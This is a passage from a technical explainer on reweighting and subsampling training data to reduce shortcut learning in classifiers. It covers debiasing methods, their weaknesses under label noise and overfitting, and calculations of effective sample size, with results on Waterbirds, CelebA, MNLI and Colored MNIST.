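| Case | $p_b$ | $p_d$ | Ordinary | Weight $1-p_b$ | Product of experts |
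|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, main model undecided | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| Conflicting, main model undecided | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.475 | 0.95 |
| Aligned, main model badly wrong | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.50 |

In the first two rows, both methods make the conflicting example push 19 times as hard as the aligned one. They differ in the third row, where the main model gets an aligned example badly wrong. The fixed weight still keeps that example's push small, while product of experts restores about half of its ordinary push. When both models already classify an aligned example correctly, product of experts still gives the main model very little training signal for learning the example's core features.

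Without information about the specific shortcut, the two methods raised accuracy on HANS from 61.5% to 68.6% with reweighting and 68.5% with product of experts. Versions with a biased model designed around the known shortcut scored 69.2% and 67.9%. Both methods lowered accuracy on MNLI itself. Utama and colleagues attributed this to having effectively less training data, since a general-purpose biased model detects several shortcuts at once and so reduces the weight of more examples.

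To fix this, they gradually weakened the biased model's influence. At training step $t$ they raised its probabilities to a power $\alpha_t$, which fell steadily from 1 to a chosen minimum, and rescaled them. With a minimum of 0, the weights would all be equal by the end of training and the shortcut could return, so they recommended a minimum close to 1. The gradual weakening raised the weighted method's score on HANS slightly, to 69.7%, but lowered the product-of-experts score to 66.8%.

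### When the biased model learns too much

All of these weights rely on the biased model failing on the conflicting examples. If it learns them too, its loss on them falls, and so does their weight. In the worked example above, a biased model that had partly memorised the conflicting example might have a loss of 0.3 on it instead of 3.0. The example's weight would then drop from 0.81 to 0.30, and the aligned examples' share of the total weight would rise from 89% to 96%.

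This failure can cancel the method's entire benefit. When Nam and colleagues trained the biased network with ordinary cross-entropy instead of GCE, the debiased network scored 49.9% on Colored MNIST at a conflict ratio of 1%, about the same as ordinary training (50.3%) and well below the full method (74.0%).

GCE doesn't fully prevent the biased model from learning core features. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2022) compared a biased model trained with GCE against one trained directly on shortcut labels. The GCE model was more accurate on test data without the correlation, which meant it had learned some core features. Its weights for aligned and conflicting examples were closer together, and the debiased model was less accurate. The biased model's accuracy is therefore a useful diagnostic. It should be high on data like the training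 set and close to chance where the shortcut fails.

Lee and colleagues then varied the biased model's training data while the debiased model kept the full set, with a conflict ratio of 1%. The table shows the debiased model's accuracy on test data without the correlation. The second dataset contains faces labelled by age, with gender as the shortcut, and the third contains cats and dogs, with fur colour as the shortcut.

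| Aligned examples kept | Conflicting examples kept | Colored MNIST | Faces | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 58.5% | 62.1% | 53.1% |
| 100% | 20% | 81.6% | 79.4% | 79.2% |
| 60% | 20% | 75.8% | 75.9% | 63.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 63.2% | 69.1% | 60.8% |

Removing most of the conflicting examples raised accuracy by 17 to 26 points. Also removing aligned examples undid much of that gain, because the biased model needs many of them to learn the shortcut.

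In practice nobody knows which examples to remove. Lee and colleagues' method, BiasEnsemble, trains five biased models from different random starting points, for 1,000 steps each. It discards an example from the biased model's data if at least three of the five give the correct label a probability below 99%. Using several models helps because a shortcut such as gender has many visible signs, and one model may rely on lips and another on hair. Adding BiasEnsemble to Learning from Failure, at the same 1% ratio, raised accuracy from 76.8% to 81.2% on Colored MNIST, from 69.2% to 75.1% on the faces, and from 71.7% to 81.5% on cats and dogs. Results on cats and dogs varied far more between runs when only one model did the filtering.

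The filter is less reliable on photographs than on synthetic data. It left 1.4% of the conflicting examples in the biased model's training data for Colored MNIST, but 24% for the faces and 51% for BAR, a set of action photographs. *Learning Debiased Classifier with Biased Committee* also uses a group of biased classifiers, each trained on a different random resample of the data, and bases each example's weight on how many of them misclassify it.

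### Missed conflicting examples and false alarms

An imperfect detector misses some conflicting examples, which then keep a low weight, and wrongly flags some aligned examples, which then get a high one. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) argues that misses do more harm. Kumar's detector needs no early stopping. It blurs each training image and checks whether a fully trained model changes its prediction, on the theory that blurring is more likely to change predictions on memorised examples.

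On Waterbirds, the detector flagged about 70% of the conflicting images, but also 7.3% of the landbirds on land and 3.5% of the waterbirds on water. Because aligned images are common, only 169 of the 462 flagged images were conflicting, a precision of 36.6%. Kumar treated flagged and unflagged images in each class as separate groups, gave the groups equal weight, and retrained. Despite the low precision, worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, most of the way to the 85.8% reached with weights based on the true groups.

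The experiment covers one dataset and one random seed, and it didn't vary misses and false alarms separately. The group counts also suggest that false alarms matter under this weighting. About 39 of the 76 flagged waterbirds are on land. Giving the flagged and unflagged waterbirds equal total weight therefore raises the share on land from 5% to about 26%, whereas a perfect detector would raise it to 50%. Eliminating only the misses would raise the share to about 30%, while eliminating only the false alarms would raise it to about 51%.

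Other work gives some support to Kumar's view. Just Train Twice does well with a precision of 19.1%, and some of its false alarms even help. Yang and colleagues point out another problem with missing conflicting examples: a method that finds only a few must give them very large weights to counteract the shortcut, which can strengthen any weaker correlation that happens to hold among those few. Their method instead clusters the network's outputs within each class during the first passes and weights each example by the inverse of its cluster's size. Present evidence favours accepting some false alarms to catch more conflicting examples, but the best trade-off probably depends on how the method turns detections into weights.

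### Weights from a small labelled validation set

These methods already need some group labels to choose their settings, so the same labels can also help set the weights. *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this with influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more.

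Their method, GSR, sets aside about 10% of the training data and trains a network on the rest in the ordinary way. It then freezes everything except the last layer, and trains that layer on the held-out examples, which start with equal weights. Half of the labelled validation set serves as a target. For each held-out example $i$, the method computes how the target loss would respond to a change in the example's weight:

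$$\frac{dR_{\text{target}}}{dw_i} = -\,\nabla R_{\text{target}}^{\top}\; H^{-1}\; \nabla \ell_i$$

$\nabla \ell_i$ is the gradient of the example's own loss, $\nabla R_{\text{target}}$ is the gradient of the target loss, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss. If the result is negative, more weight on the example would lower the target loss, so the method raises its weight. Otherwise it lowers the weight, to zero if necessary. The method then retrains the last layer and repeats the calculation, with most emphasis on the target groups that have had the highest losses. Restricting the method to the last layer keeps $H$ small and makes the loss convex, so the formula is exact.

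Worst-group accuracy was 92.9% on Waterbirds, 87.0% on CelebA, 78.5% on MNLI and 71.7% on CivilComments. The average of these, 82.5%, is slightly higher than the 82.0% that Qiao and colleagues list for group DRO, which needs group labels for the whole training set. Leaving out the curvature term lowered the worst-group average to 79.4%. The method reduces average accuracy, and it can't improve the features in the frozen layers. It also needs the other half of the validation set to choose settings, because the weights can overfit the target half.

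The learned weights differ from inverse-frequency weights, which give every group the same total weight. All the small groups gained weight, but not every large group lost it, and the best models were trained with unequal group totals. Weights also varied widely within each group. One of the five highest-weighted Waterbirds images had a background that mixed land and water, which a yes-or-no shortcut label describes poorly.

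Jo and colleagues use the labelled validation examples in a different way, as a picture of what the training data should look like. Their method, POTER, is based on optimal transport, the problem of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. It works in four steps:

1. It builds a reference set from the conflicting groups in the validation data. For Waterbirds this means 466 landbirds on water and 133 waterbirds on land.
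2. A pretrained network that has never seen the task converts all images into feature vectors. The cost of moving a training image to a reference image is the squared distance between their vectors, and moves between classes are forbidden.
3. Solving the transport problem gives each training image a number $f_i$, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that image had more weight. It is high for images that are unlike the reference set or over-represented in the training data.
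4. The weight of each image is proportional to $\exp(-f_i/\tau)$, where $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights differ. The method then gives each class the same total weight and caps the largest weights.

The model then trains only once, sampling images according to these weights. On Waterbirds, the average weights are 0.31 for landbirds on land, 6.32 for landbirds on water, 10.19 for waterbirds on land and 1.87 for waterbirds on water. Here too, an aligned group (waterbirds on water) gains weight because it belongs to the rarer class.

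Weighting each training image only by its distance to the nearest reference images works much less well than POTER, with a worst-group accuracy of 76.7% against 90.9%. When only distance counts, any number of training images can be close to the same few reference images and all receive high weights, but in the transport problem they have to share a limited amount of reference weight.

The next table gives worst-group accuracy from Jo and colleagues' benchmark. Most of the figures for the other methods come from earlier papers. Colored MNIST is their noisy two-class version.

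| Dataset | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO | POTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.6% | 83.8% | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| CelebA | 47.7% | 81.5% | 89.3% | 90.4% |
| CivilComments | 58.6% | 69.3% | 69.0% | 71.0% |
| Colored MNIST | 3.4% | 67.3% | 73.1% | 72.5% |

POTER has the best result on three of the four datasets among the listed methods that use only validation group labels. Its lead on Waterbirds is within the variation between runs, and Qiao and colleagues' 92.9% is higher. POTER also needs few labels, which is more useful in practice. With a tenth of the reference set, about 60 images, it reached 89.8% on Waterbirds. A version that used the whole validation set without any group labels reached 89.3%, probably in large part because each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water in the Waterbirds validation set. How to handle a group missing from the validation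 data remains an open problem.

### Mislabelled examples

A high loss can also mean that the label is wrong. If someone labels a landbird on land "waterbird", a biased model's prediction will disagree with the label, as it would for a real waterbird on land. On Waterbirds, such errors quickly outnumber the examples the method is meant to find as the error rate rises. If 30% of labels were flipped at random, about 1,050 landbirds on land would be labelled "waterbird", compared with only about 39 correctly labelled waterbirds on land.

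Jo and colleagues collected worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds at several rates of random label noise. AFR retrains a network's last layer with more weight on high-loss examples, KNN-RAD first corrects labels by comparing each example with its neighbours, and END selects examples by the model's uncertainty.

| Method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
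| AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 52.9% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |

Mislabelled examples harm Just Train Twice most, because it repeats every one whose given label differs from the first model's prediction. Group DRO uses shortcut labels, but it is also affected because it gives more weight to groups with high losses. POTER is less affected because it sets weights by comparing features, not losses. It gives the mislabelled landbird a low weight because the image's features differ too much from those of real waterbirds on land.

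Noise confined to the conflicting groups is even harder for methods that rely on neighbours. With 60% of those groups' labels flipped, KNN-RAD fell to 7.5% on Waterbirds, while POTER kept 78.3%. POTER depends on the reference labels, however, and its score fell to 82.5% when 30% of them were flipped. It also has no advantage on CivilComments, where AFR scored 63.3% and POTER 63.1% with 30% noise. Jo and colleagues explain that the main difficulty there is that toxic comments are rare, which AFR corrects by balancing the classes.

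GSR also seems to tolerate label noise. Its worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when Qiao and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the held-out labels, because GSR gave almost all the mislabelled examples from small groups weights near zero. This was an easier test than Jo and colleagues', since the noise affected only the examples used to retrain the last layer.

The highest-weighted examples are worth inspecting before training, because a loss-based method will make the model worse if many of them have wrong labels. If the budget for checking labels is limited, the small validation set should come first.

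### Training data with no conflicting examples

Nam and colleagues state that their method assumes some conflicting examples exist. Without any, the biased model can classify the whole training set correctly, and any errors it makes come from unusual or mislabelled examples. As with the empty groups in the previous section, no weights can make up for the missing examples.

However, photographs can't always be divided clearly into aligned and conflicting examples. For BAR, Nam and colleagues trained only on typical pairs of action and place, such as climbing on a rock wall or diving underwater, and tested on untypical ones. Learning from Failure still raised accuracy from 51.9% to 63.0%. The researchers attributed the gain to the method's emphasis on relatively hard images, in some of which the place may have been a weaker clue.

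If the shortcut really is perfect, the missing information has to come from outside the training set. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, report that methods of this kind fail in that setting, and propose using unlabelled data from elsewhere. They train one model normally and then a second that must fit the same training labels while disagreeing with the first on the outside data. For two classes, the second model's loss includes the following penalty on each outside example:

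$$-\log\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big)$$

$p_1(0)$ is the first model's probability for class 0, and so on. The penalty is small only when the two models confidently predict different classes. If the first model relies on the background, the second can't also rely on it and still disagree, so it has to find another feature that explains the training labels, though not necessarily the right one. Pagliardini and colleagues suggest either averaging the models or choosing between them with some labelled data from the intended use.

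## Checking how much of the training set the weights leave in use

Reweighting keeps every example in the training set, but it can leave most of them with very little influence. In the cow and camel data, equal group weights give half of the total weight to 100 photographs, and the other 1,900 share the rest. The effective sample size measures how much precision this loses, and it takes one line of code to compute from the weights.

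### Effective sample size

Suppose each example $i$ contributes a value $Y_i$, such as its loss, and these values are independent and all have variance $\sigma^2$. If the weights $w_i$ are fixed, the variance of the weighted average is

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i Y_i}{\sum_i w_i}\right) = \sigma^2\,\frac{\sum_i w_i^2}{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}$$

An ordinary average of $m$ values has variance $\sigma^2/m$. The effective sample size is the $m$ that makes the two variances equal:

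$$n_e = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals the number of examples $n$ when all weights are equal, and it approaches 1 as the weight concentrates on a single example. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, gives the same derivation and describes a simulation of 10,000 random draws in which a poor choice of weights reduced the effective sample size to 4.9. A single draw had 43% of the weight.

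For a training set with conflict ratio $p$, suppose the conflicting examples together get a share $s$ of the total weight, divided equally among them. Each conflicting example then has weight $s/(pn)$, and each aligned one has $(1-s)/((1-p)n)$. The weights add up to 1, so $n_e$ is one divided by the sum of their squares:

$$\frac{n_e}{n} = \frac{1}{\dfrac{s^2}{p} + \dfrac{(1-s)^2}{1-p}}$$

If the two kinds of example get equal total weight, $s$ is one half and the formula simplifies to

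$$\frac{n_e}{n} = 4p(1-p)$$

The cow and camel data have a conflict ratio of 5%, so the effective sample size is 19% of the 2,000 examples, or 380. With ten classes, as in Colored MNIST, equal group weights give the conflicting examples 90% of the total weight, which leaves a smaller share of the data in use.

| Conflict ratio | Two classes, equal group weights | Two classes, subsampling | Ten classes, equal group weights |
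|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 10% | 6.2% |
| 2% | 7.8% | 4% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 4.0% | 2% | 1.2% |
| 0.5% | 2.0% | 1% | 0.6% |

With two classes and few conflicting examples, reweighting has about twice the effective sample size of subsampling, and never more than twice. Half of the weighted average comes from the conflicting examples, and adding aligned examples doesn't make that half more precise. The effective sample size of reweighting therefore never exceeds four times the number of conflicting examples, while subsampling keeps two times that number.

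Milder weights leave more of the data in use. In the earlier example of Learning from Failure at a conflict ratio of 1%, the conflicting examples had 11% of the total weight, so the effective sample size was about 50% of the data. Once the biased network became more confident and the conflicting examples' share rose to 85%, the effective sample size would be 1.4%. Logging it throughout training is therefore worthwhile for methods that update the weights as they train.

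### Waterbirds and CelebA

With $K$ groups of sizes $n_g$ and equal total weight for each, the formula becomes

$$n_e = \frac{K^2}{\sum_g 1/n_g}$$

For Waterbirds this is

$$\frac{16}{\frac{1}{3498}+\frac{1}{184}+\frac{1}{56}+\frac{1}{1057}} \approx 652$$

The table below compares several ways of setting the weights. Its figures are calculated from the group counts that Jo and colleagues list, not taken from the results of their experiments.

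| Weights | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for every example | 4,795 (100%) | 162,770 (100%) |
| POTER (upper bound) | 1,340 (28%) | 62,200 (38%) |
| Makar and colleagues' weights | 1,190 (25%) | 118,000 (73%) |
| Inverse-frequency weights | 652 (14%) | 20,200 (12%) |
| Subsampling to equal groups | 224 (5%) | 5,548 (3%) |

The POTER figures are upper bounds because Jo and colleagues publish only the average weight in each group. For a given total, the sum of squared weights is smallest when all the weights in a group are equal, so any variation within groups lowers the effective sample size. The variation is large. On Waterbirds, the middle half of the weights runs from 0.34 to 7.79 for landbirds on water and from 0.91 to 16.07 for waterbirds on land.

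Makar and colleagues' weights leave far more of CelebA in use than inverse-frequency weights do, because they keep the classes as unequal as they were. Only 15% of the people in CelebA are blond. Inverse-frequency weights raise that share to 50%, which takes a weight of 29 for each blond man, while Makar and colleagues' formula gives each of them 7.3. Much of the data that inverse-frequency weights leave unused on CelebA is therefore lost to balancing the classes rather than to removing the shortcut.

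The effective sample size depends largely on the smallest group. Under inverse-frequency weights, Waterbirds has an effective sample size of 652. An unlimited supply of landbirds on land would raise it only to 660, and discarding 3,000 of the existing 3,498 would lower it to about 610. Adding 56 more waterbirds on land, the smallest group, would raise it to 1,026.

It also helps to compute the effective sample size for each class separately. With inverse-frequency weights, it is 699 for the landbirds in Waterbirds but only 213 for the waterbirds, which is small for a class that includes seventeen kinds of bird.

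### What the number leaves out

The formula uses only the weights, so it can't detect a lack of diversity, as Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) point out in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*. Fifty photographs of the same gull count as much as fifty photographs of different birds. Resampling makes the problem worse, because all the drawn examples have equal weight and the formula returns the full sample size even if they are copies of one example. Suppose a sampler draws 4,795 Waterbirds images with all four groups equally likely. The formula gives 4,795 for the drawn images, although each waterbird on land appears about 21 times. It should instead be applied to each distinct image's probability of selection, which gives 652 again.

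Elvira and colleagues also note that the same weights can work well for estimating one quantity and very badly for another, yet the formula gives the same effective sample size for both. For example, a model's average loss on waterbirds pictured on land depends on 56 photographs, regardless of the effective sample size of the whole training set.

The derivation also assumes that the weights are unrelated to the values being averaged, and Owen warns that in practice they are linked. Reweighting to remove a shortcut links them deliberately, because it gives large weights to the examples that are hard for the model. If losses vary more among those examples than among the aligned ones, the effective sample size overstates the precision of the weighted loss.

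A more basic limitation is that the formula describes the variance of an average, and a network does much more than compute an average. It may learn what a beak looks like from thousands of aligned photographs with small weights. It may also memorise the photographs with large weights and then learn little more from them.

A high effective sample size does not mean that the weights are good. Giving every example the same weight produces the highest possible value but leaves the shortcut in place. LaBonte and colleagues found that cutting the landbirds in Waterbirds to the number of waterbirds lowers worst-group accuracy, even though it keeps 2,226 images, ten times as many as subsampling to equal groups. The measure is most useful for comparing sets of weights that weaken the shortcut equally. A very low value is a warning that the result may depend on a few dozen examples.

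### How far to go towards equal groups

The loss of precision can outweigh the benefit of equal groups. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, worked out the trade-off for linear regression. In their example, two groups have the same slopes, meaning that each of the $d$ features has the same effect on the outcome in both. The groups differ only in their intercepts, $a_1$ and $a_0$, but the fitted model has a single intercept for everyone. Let $p$ be the smaller group's share of the training data, $s$ its share of the weight and $t$ its share of the test data. For large $n$, the expected squared error, beyond the unavoidable noise of variance $\sigma^2$, is approximately

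$$\big[t(1-s)^2+(1-t)s^2\big](a_1-a_0)^2 \;+\; \sigma^2\left[\frac{s^2}{p}+\frac{(1-s)^2}{1-p}\right]\frac{d+1}{n}$$

The first term is bias, which is smallest when the weights match the test data ($s=t$). The second is variance, which is smallest when every example counts equally ($s=p$). The bracket in the variance term also appears in the formula for the effective sample size, so the variance term equals $\sigma^2(d+1)/n_e$. At least in this model, $n_e$ takes the place of the number of training examples.

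The best share of the weight is between the two extremes:

$$s^* = \frac{t+\eta p}{1+\eta}, \qquad \eta=\frac{\sigma^2(d+1)}{n\,(a_1-a_0)^2\,p(1-p)}$$

Suppose there are 2,000 training examples, 5% of them in the smaller group, and the test set has groups of equal size. If the model has 95 coefficients, including the intercept, and the noise variance and the squared difference between the intercepts are both 1, then $\eta$ is exactly 1.

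| Smaller group's share of the weight | Bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (ordinary training) | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 27.5% (best) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 50% (equal groups) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Here, weighting the groups equally is no better than ordinary training, and the best choice is halfway between the two. With 20,000 examples, the best share would be 46%, close to full balance.

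There is no such formula for a neural network, so Holstege and colleagues search for the group weights. They train the model on one part of the data using a given set of these weights, measure its loss on a held-out part with the groups in their intended proportions, and adjust the weights to reduce that loss. They applied this to methods that retrain only a network's last layer, and it generally improved both average and worst-group accuracy. The gains were larger when the training set or the smallest groups were small, as the formula predicts.

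Other results also suggest that exact balance is often unnecessary. Qiao and colleagues' best models, for example, had unequal group totals. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024) estimates how much each training example contributes to the model's bias and removes the worst ones. On CelebA-Age, which has 40,000 majority and 10,000 minority examples, full balance would require discarding 30,000 images, but the paper reports that removing 10,000 well-chosen ones was enough.

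### More weight or more conflicting examples

An experiment can show whether a network suffers from having few distinct conflicting examples, which effective sample size can't show. In their 2021 paper, which described the problem as one of diversity, Lee and colleagues separately varied the pool of conflicting training images and the share of those images in each batch. The pool came from either the 5% or the 1% version of a dataset, and conflicting images made up either half of each 256-image batch (128 images) or about 1% of it (2 images).

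The Colored MNIST pools had 2,449 and 491 conflicting images, and the Corrupted CIFAR-10 pools had 2,242 and 442. The table gives the mean accuracy over three runs and its standard deviation, measured on test data that lacks the correlation.

| Pool of conflicting images | Share of each batch | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% version | half | 83.77% ± 2.03 | 46.99% ± 0.82 |
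| 5% version | 1% | 77.97% ± 6.00 | 36.66% ± 0.55 |
| 1% version | half | 67.19% ± 1.99 | 33.08% ± 0.80 |
| 1% version | 1% | 49.91% ± 4.22 | 23.98% ± 0.00 |

Compared with the bottom row, showing the same images 64 times as often raised accuracy by 17 points on Colored MNIST and 9 on Corrupted CIFAR-10, while using five times as many distinct images raised it by 28 and 13 points. Lee and colleagues concluded that diversity matters more than the sampling ratio, and proposed a method that creates new combinations by swapping features between images.

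Across the four rows, effective sample size does not track accuracy. Calculated from the image counts for Colored MNIST, the effective sample sizes are 17%, 97%, 3.5% and 100% of the data, from the top row to the bottom. The row with the highest value has the worst accuracy, because its batches leave the shortcut almost untouched. The two rows where conflicting images fill half of each batch make a fairer comparison, and of these, the one with the larger effective sample size has the better accuracy.

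The conclusion about diversity depends on comparing the two middle rows, and on Colored MNIST that comparison is uncertain. The difference is 10.8 points, but each row has only three runs and one has a standard deviation of 6 points. A 95% confidence interval calculated from these figures runs from about −3 to 24 points. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 the difference is only 3.6 points but much more certain, with an interval from about 2 to 5 points. When half of each batch is conflicting, a larger pool has a clear effect on both datasets, at 17 and 14 points.

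The standard deviation of 0.00 looks odd, because it means that three runs gave the same accuracy to two decimal places. That is unlikely unless the runs shared a random seed or the figure is a misprint. Ordinary training on the 1% datasets provides a check on the bottom row, since its batches also contain about 1% conflicting images. It scored 52.1% on Colored MNIST and 25.8% on Corrupted CIFAR-10, each about two points above the bottom row. Differences of about two points between rows therefore mean little, but most of the differences in the table are much larger.

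A larger problem is that the two pools differ in size as well as variety. The 5% pool has more kinds of handwriting, but it also has more images, so each one appears less often. When half of each batch is conflicting images, an image from the smaller Colored MNIST pool appears about once every 4 batches, and one from the larger pool about once every 19. The model would therefore have less opportunity to memorise individual images from the larger pool even if that pool contained no new styles. Separating the two explanations would require comparing pools of equal size, one with varied digits and one with similar ones. The distinction hardly matters when deciding whether to collect more conflicting data, since new images normally both add variety and reduce repetition.

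The experiment may also underestimate what weighting can do. With ten classes, giving every group equal weight would make 90% of each batch conflicting examples. The experiment used 50%, so the colour still pointed to the correct digit half the time, compared with 10% by chance. A share of 90% might have removed more of the shortcut, or it might have led to more memorising.

On Colored MNIST, oversampling conflicting images to fill half of each batch improved on ordinary training by 15 points with the 1% dataset but by less than 2 points with the 5% dataset. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the gain was between 7 and 8 points with both. This simple form of reweighting was well worth doing in three of the four cases, but on both benchmarks ordinary training with the 5% dataset beat oversampling with the 1% dataset. The table includes no test of whether the variety in the aligned images could replace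 the missing conflicting ones.

### Why subsampling is hard to beat

Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2023) proved in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* that a better algorithm can't always make use of the unused part of the training set. "Undersampling" is another name for subsampling. Their theorems concern the minimax excess risk, which is the excess risk that the best algorithm achieves on the hardest problem in a given class. Excess risk is how much higher a classifier's error rate is than the lowest possible one.

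In their setting, each input is a number between 0 and 1 and has one of two labels. The training set has $n_{\text{maj}}$ examples from a majority group and $n_{\text{min}}$ from a minority group, and the algorithm is given each example's group. Both groups are equally common in the test data. The only other assumption is smoothness, meaning that the relevant probabilities can't change faster than the input does.

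In the first version of the problem, the groups are the two classes. Any algorithm then has a worst-case excess risk of at least

$$\frac{1}{600\; n_{\text{min}}^{1/3}}$$

The number of majority examples does not appear in the bound. To classify an input, an algorithm has to judge which class is more likely to produce it. Unlimited majority data would determine one of the two likelihoods exactly but leave the other as uncertain as before.

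The second version is closer to the shortcut problem. Both groups follow the same rule for assigning labels to inputs, but they contain different inputs. The result depends on how much these inputs overlap, measured by a number $\tau$ that is 0 if the groups have no inputs in common and 1 if their distributions are identical. The excess risk is now at least

$$\frac{1}{200\,\big(n_{\text{min}}(2-\tau)+n_{\text{maj}}\,\tau\big)^{1/3}}$$

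The expression in the large brackets acts as the number of useful examples. With 950 majority and 50 minority examples, it is 100 when there is no overlap, the same as the size of the subsampled dataset. It rises to 145 at 5% overlap, 550 at 50%, and 1,000, the whole training set, at full overlap. Majority examples start to matter only when the overlap is well above the ratio of minority to majority examples, which is about 5% here.

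Chatterji and colleagues also proved that subsampling achieves the rate in the first bound. Their algorithm subsamples the groups to equal size, divides the input range into about $n_{\text{min}}^{1/3}$ intervals, and predicts the most common label in each. Its excess risk is at most a constant times $1/n_{\text{min}}^{1/3}$ in both versions of the problem. Without substantial overlap, no algorithm can improve on this in the worst case by more than a constant factor. At this rate, halving the excess risk takes eight times as many minority examples.

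The theorems describe how the error shrinks, but not its size. For a minority group of 56 examples, the first bound guarantees an excess error of only 0.04 percentage points. Two algorithms whose errors differ by a constant factor are equally good by this standard, though in practice one might have half the error of the other. The analysis also covers only one-dimensional inputs, although the researchers say it extends easily to more dimensions.

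To see whether neural networks behave similarly, researchers trained them to tell cats from dogs. They started with 2,500 cat images and 500 dog images and used 80% of the images for training. Adding only dog images raised accuracy on a balanced test set by about 6 points. Adding only cat images gave little or no gain and sometimes lowered accuracy. Adding both in the original ratio was less than 2 points better than adding only dog images. These results held for two weighted losses, with five runs of each.

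Extra majority data was unlikely to help much in this experiment, because more pictures of cats contain little information about dogs. In Waterbirds, the aligned and conflicting examples include the same classes, so another photograph of a gull on water still shows what gulls look like. The experiment therefore doesn't show that aligned examples would be equally useless there.

Results on standard datasets are mixed, which fits the theory. Chatterji and colleagues collected published results for six datasets, including the four in Youbi Idrissi and colleagues' comparison. Subsampling came within about 4 points of the best method on every dataset except MNLI and an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes. On the unbalanced CIFAR-100, subsampling scored 53.1%, compared with 59.5% for the best method. The examples discarded from these two datasets evidently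 contained something useful that another method could extract.

*Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion for class imbalance. It derives error bounds for discarding majority examples and for adding minority ones, by repeating examples or generating synthetic ones. The main term is larger for discarding, because fewer examples remain. Adding examples introduces a further error, which depends on how well the repeated or synthetic examples represent the real minority class. With repeated examples, that error depends on the number of original minority examples, so keeping the majority data doesn't remove the dependence on a small group.

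### What the groups have to share

The overlap in a shortcut problem is close to zero when measured on raw images. A person can usually identify both the bird and the background in a Waterbirds picture, so the same picture can't be both aligned and conflicting. The theorem then implies that no algorithm that assumes only smoothness can reliably beat subsampling. The hardest problems allowed by that assumption include ones where the appearance of waterbirds on water gives no information about their appearance on land.

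In real pictures, a gull looks much the same on either background. If a method could reduce each picture to the bird alone, the waterbirds on water and on land would overlap almost completely, and the aligned examples would become useful. Chatterji and colleagues conclude more generally that an algorithm has to exploit some specific structure in the difference between training and test data. General-purpose reweighting assumes no such structure. It makes the shortcut less useful, but it doesn't specify which parts of an aligned picture the network should learn from.

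A correct assumption about how the groups differ can make reweighting unnecessary. In the regression example from Holstege and colleagues, the groups have the same slopes but different intercepts. If the model has a separate intercept for each group, ordinary least squares with equal weights estimates the slopes correctly and makes full use of all 2,000 examples, including the aligned ones. Giving the groups equal total weight would only make the slope estimates less precise, as if there were 380 examples.

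Assuming that both groups have the same slopes does harm if the slopes actually differ. The model would then fit a mixture of the two groups' slopes, with 95% of the weight on the aligned group's, and its predictions for the conflicting group would be wrong. Collecting more aligned examples would reduce the uncertainty in its estimates without correcting this error.

The assumption that core features look the same with and without the shortcut is more plausible for some datasets than others. It suits Waterbirds, because a pasted bird looks the same on any background. It is less safe for CelebA, where blond men often have shorter hair than blond women, so photographs of the women may teach a network less about the men. Age and gender are harder still to separate, since many signs of ageing look different in men and women. Lee and colleagues give these two attributes as an example of features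 that their own method struggles to separate completely. Before relying on a method that learns from aligned examples, it is worth keeping enough conflicting examples out of training to test the assumption.

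## Training with the weights, or discarding data instead

Correct weights define the right loss, but a large network can bring that loss as close to zero by using the shortcut and memorising the exceptions as it can by recognising the bird. This is true for any positive weights, so the weights alone don't determine which solution the network learns.

### Why the weights fade on separable data

The problem is easiest to see in a linear classifier with two classes. Suppose the data are separable, meaning that some flat boundary puts every training example on the correct side. Each example has a margin $m_i$, which is the classifier's score for the correct class. It is positive if the prediction is right and grows with confidence. When margins are large, the weighted logistic loss is approximately

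$$\sum_i w_i\, e^{-m_i} = \sum_i e^{-(m_i-\log w_i)}$$

Weighting an example therefore has the same effect as subtracting a fixed amount from its margin. In the cow and camel data, a conflicting photograph has 19 times the weight of an aligned one, which is equivalent to lowering the conflicting photograph's margin by $\log 19$, or about 2.9.

That amount matters less as training continues. Multiplying all the parameters by the same factor increases every margin and lowers the loss without moving the boundary, so training keeps making the parameters larger. Suppose an aligned photograph has a margin of 10 and a conflicting one has a margin of 11. Because of its weight, the conflicting photograph has about 7 times as much influence on the next update as the aligned one. Once the parameters have grown tenfold, the margins are 100 and 110, and the aligned photograph has about 1,160 times as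 much influence as the conflicting one. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary affect the updates, whatever their weights.

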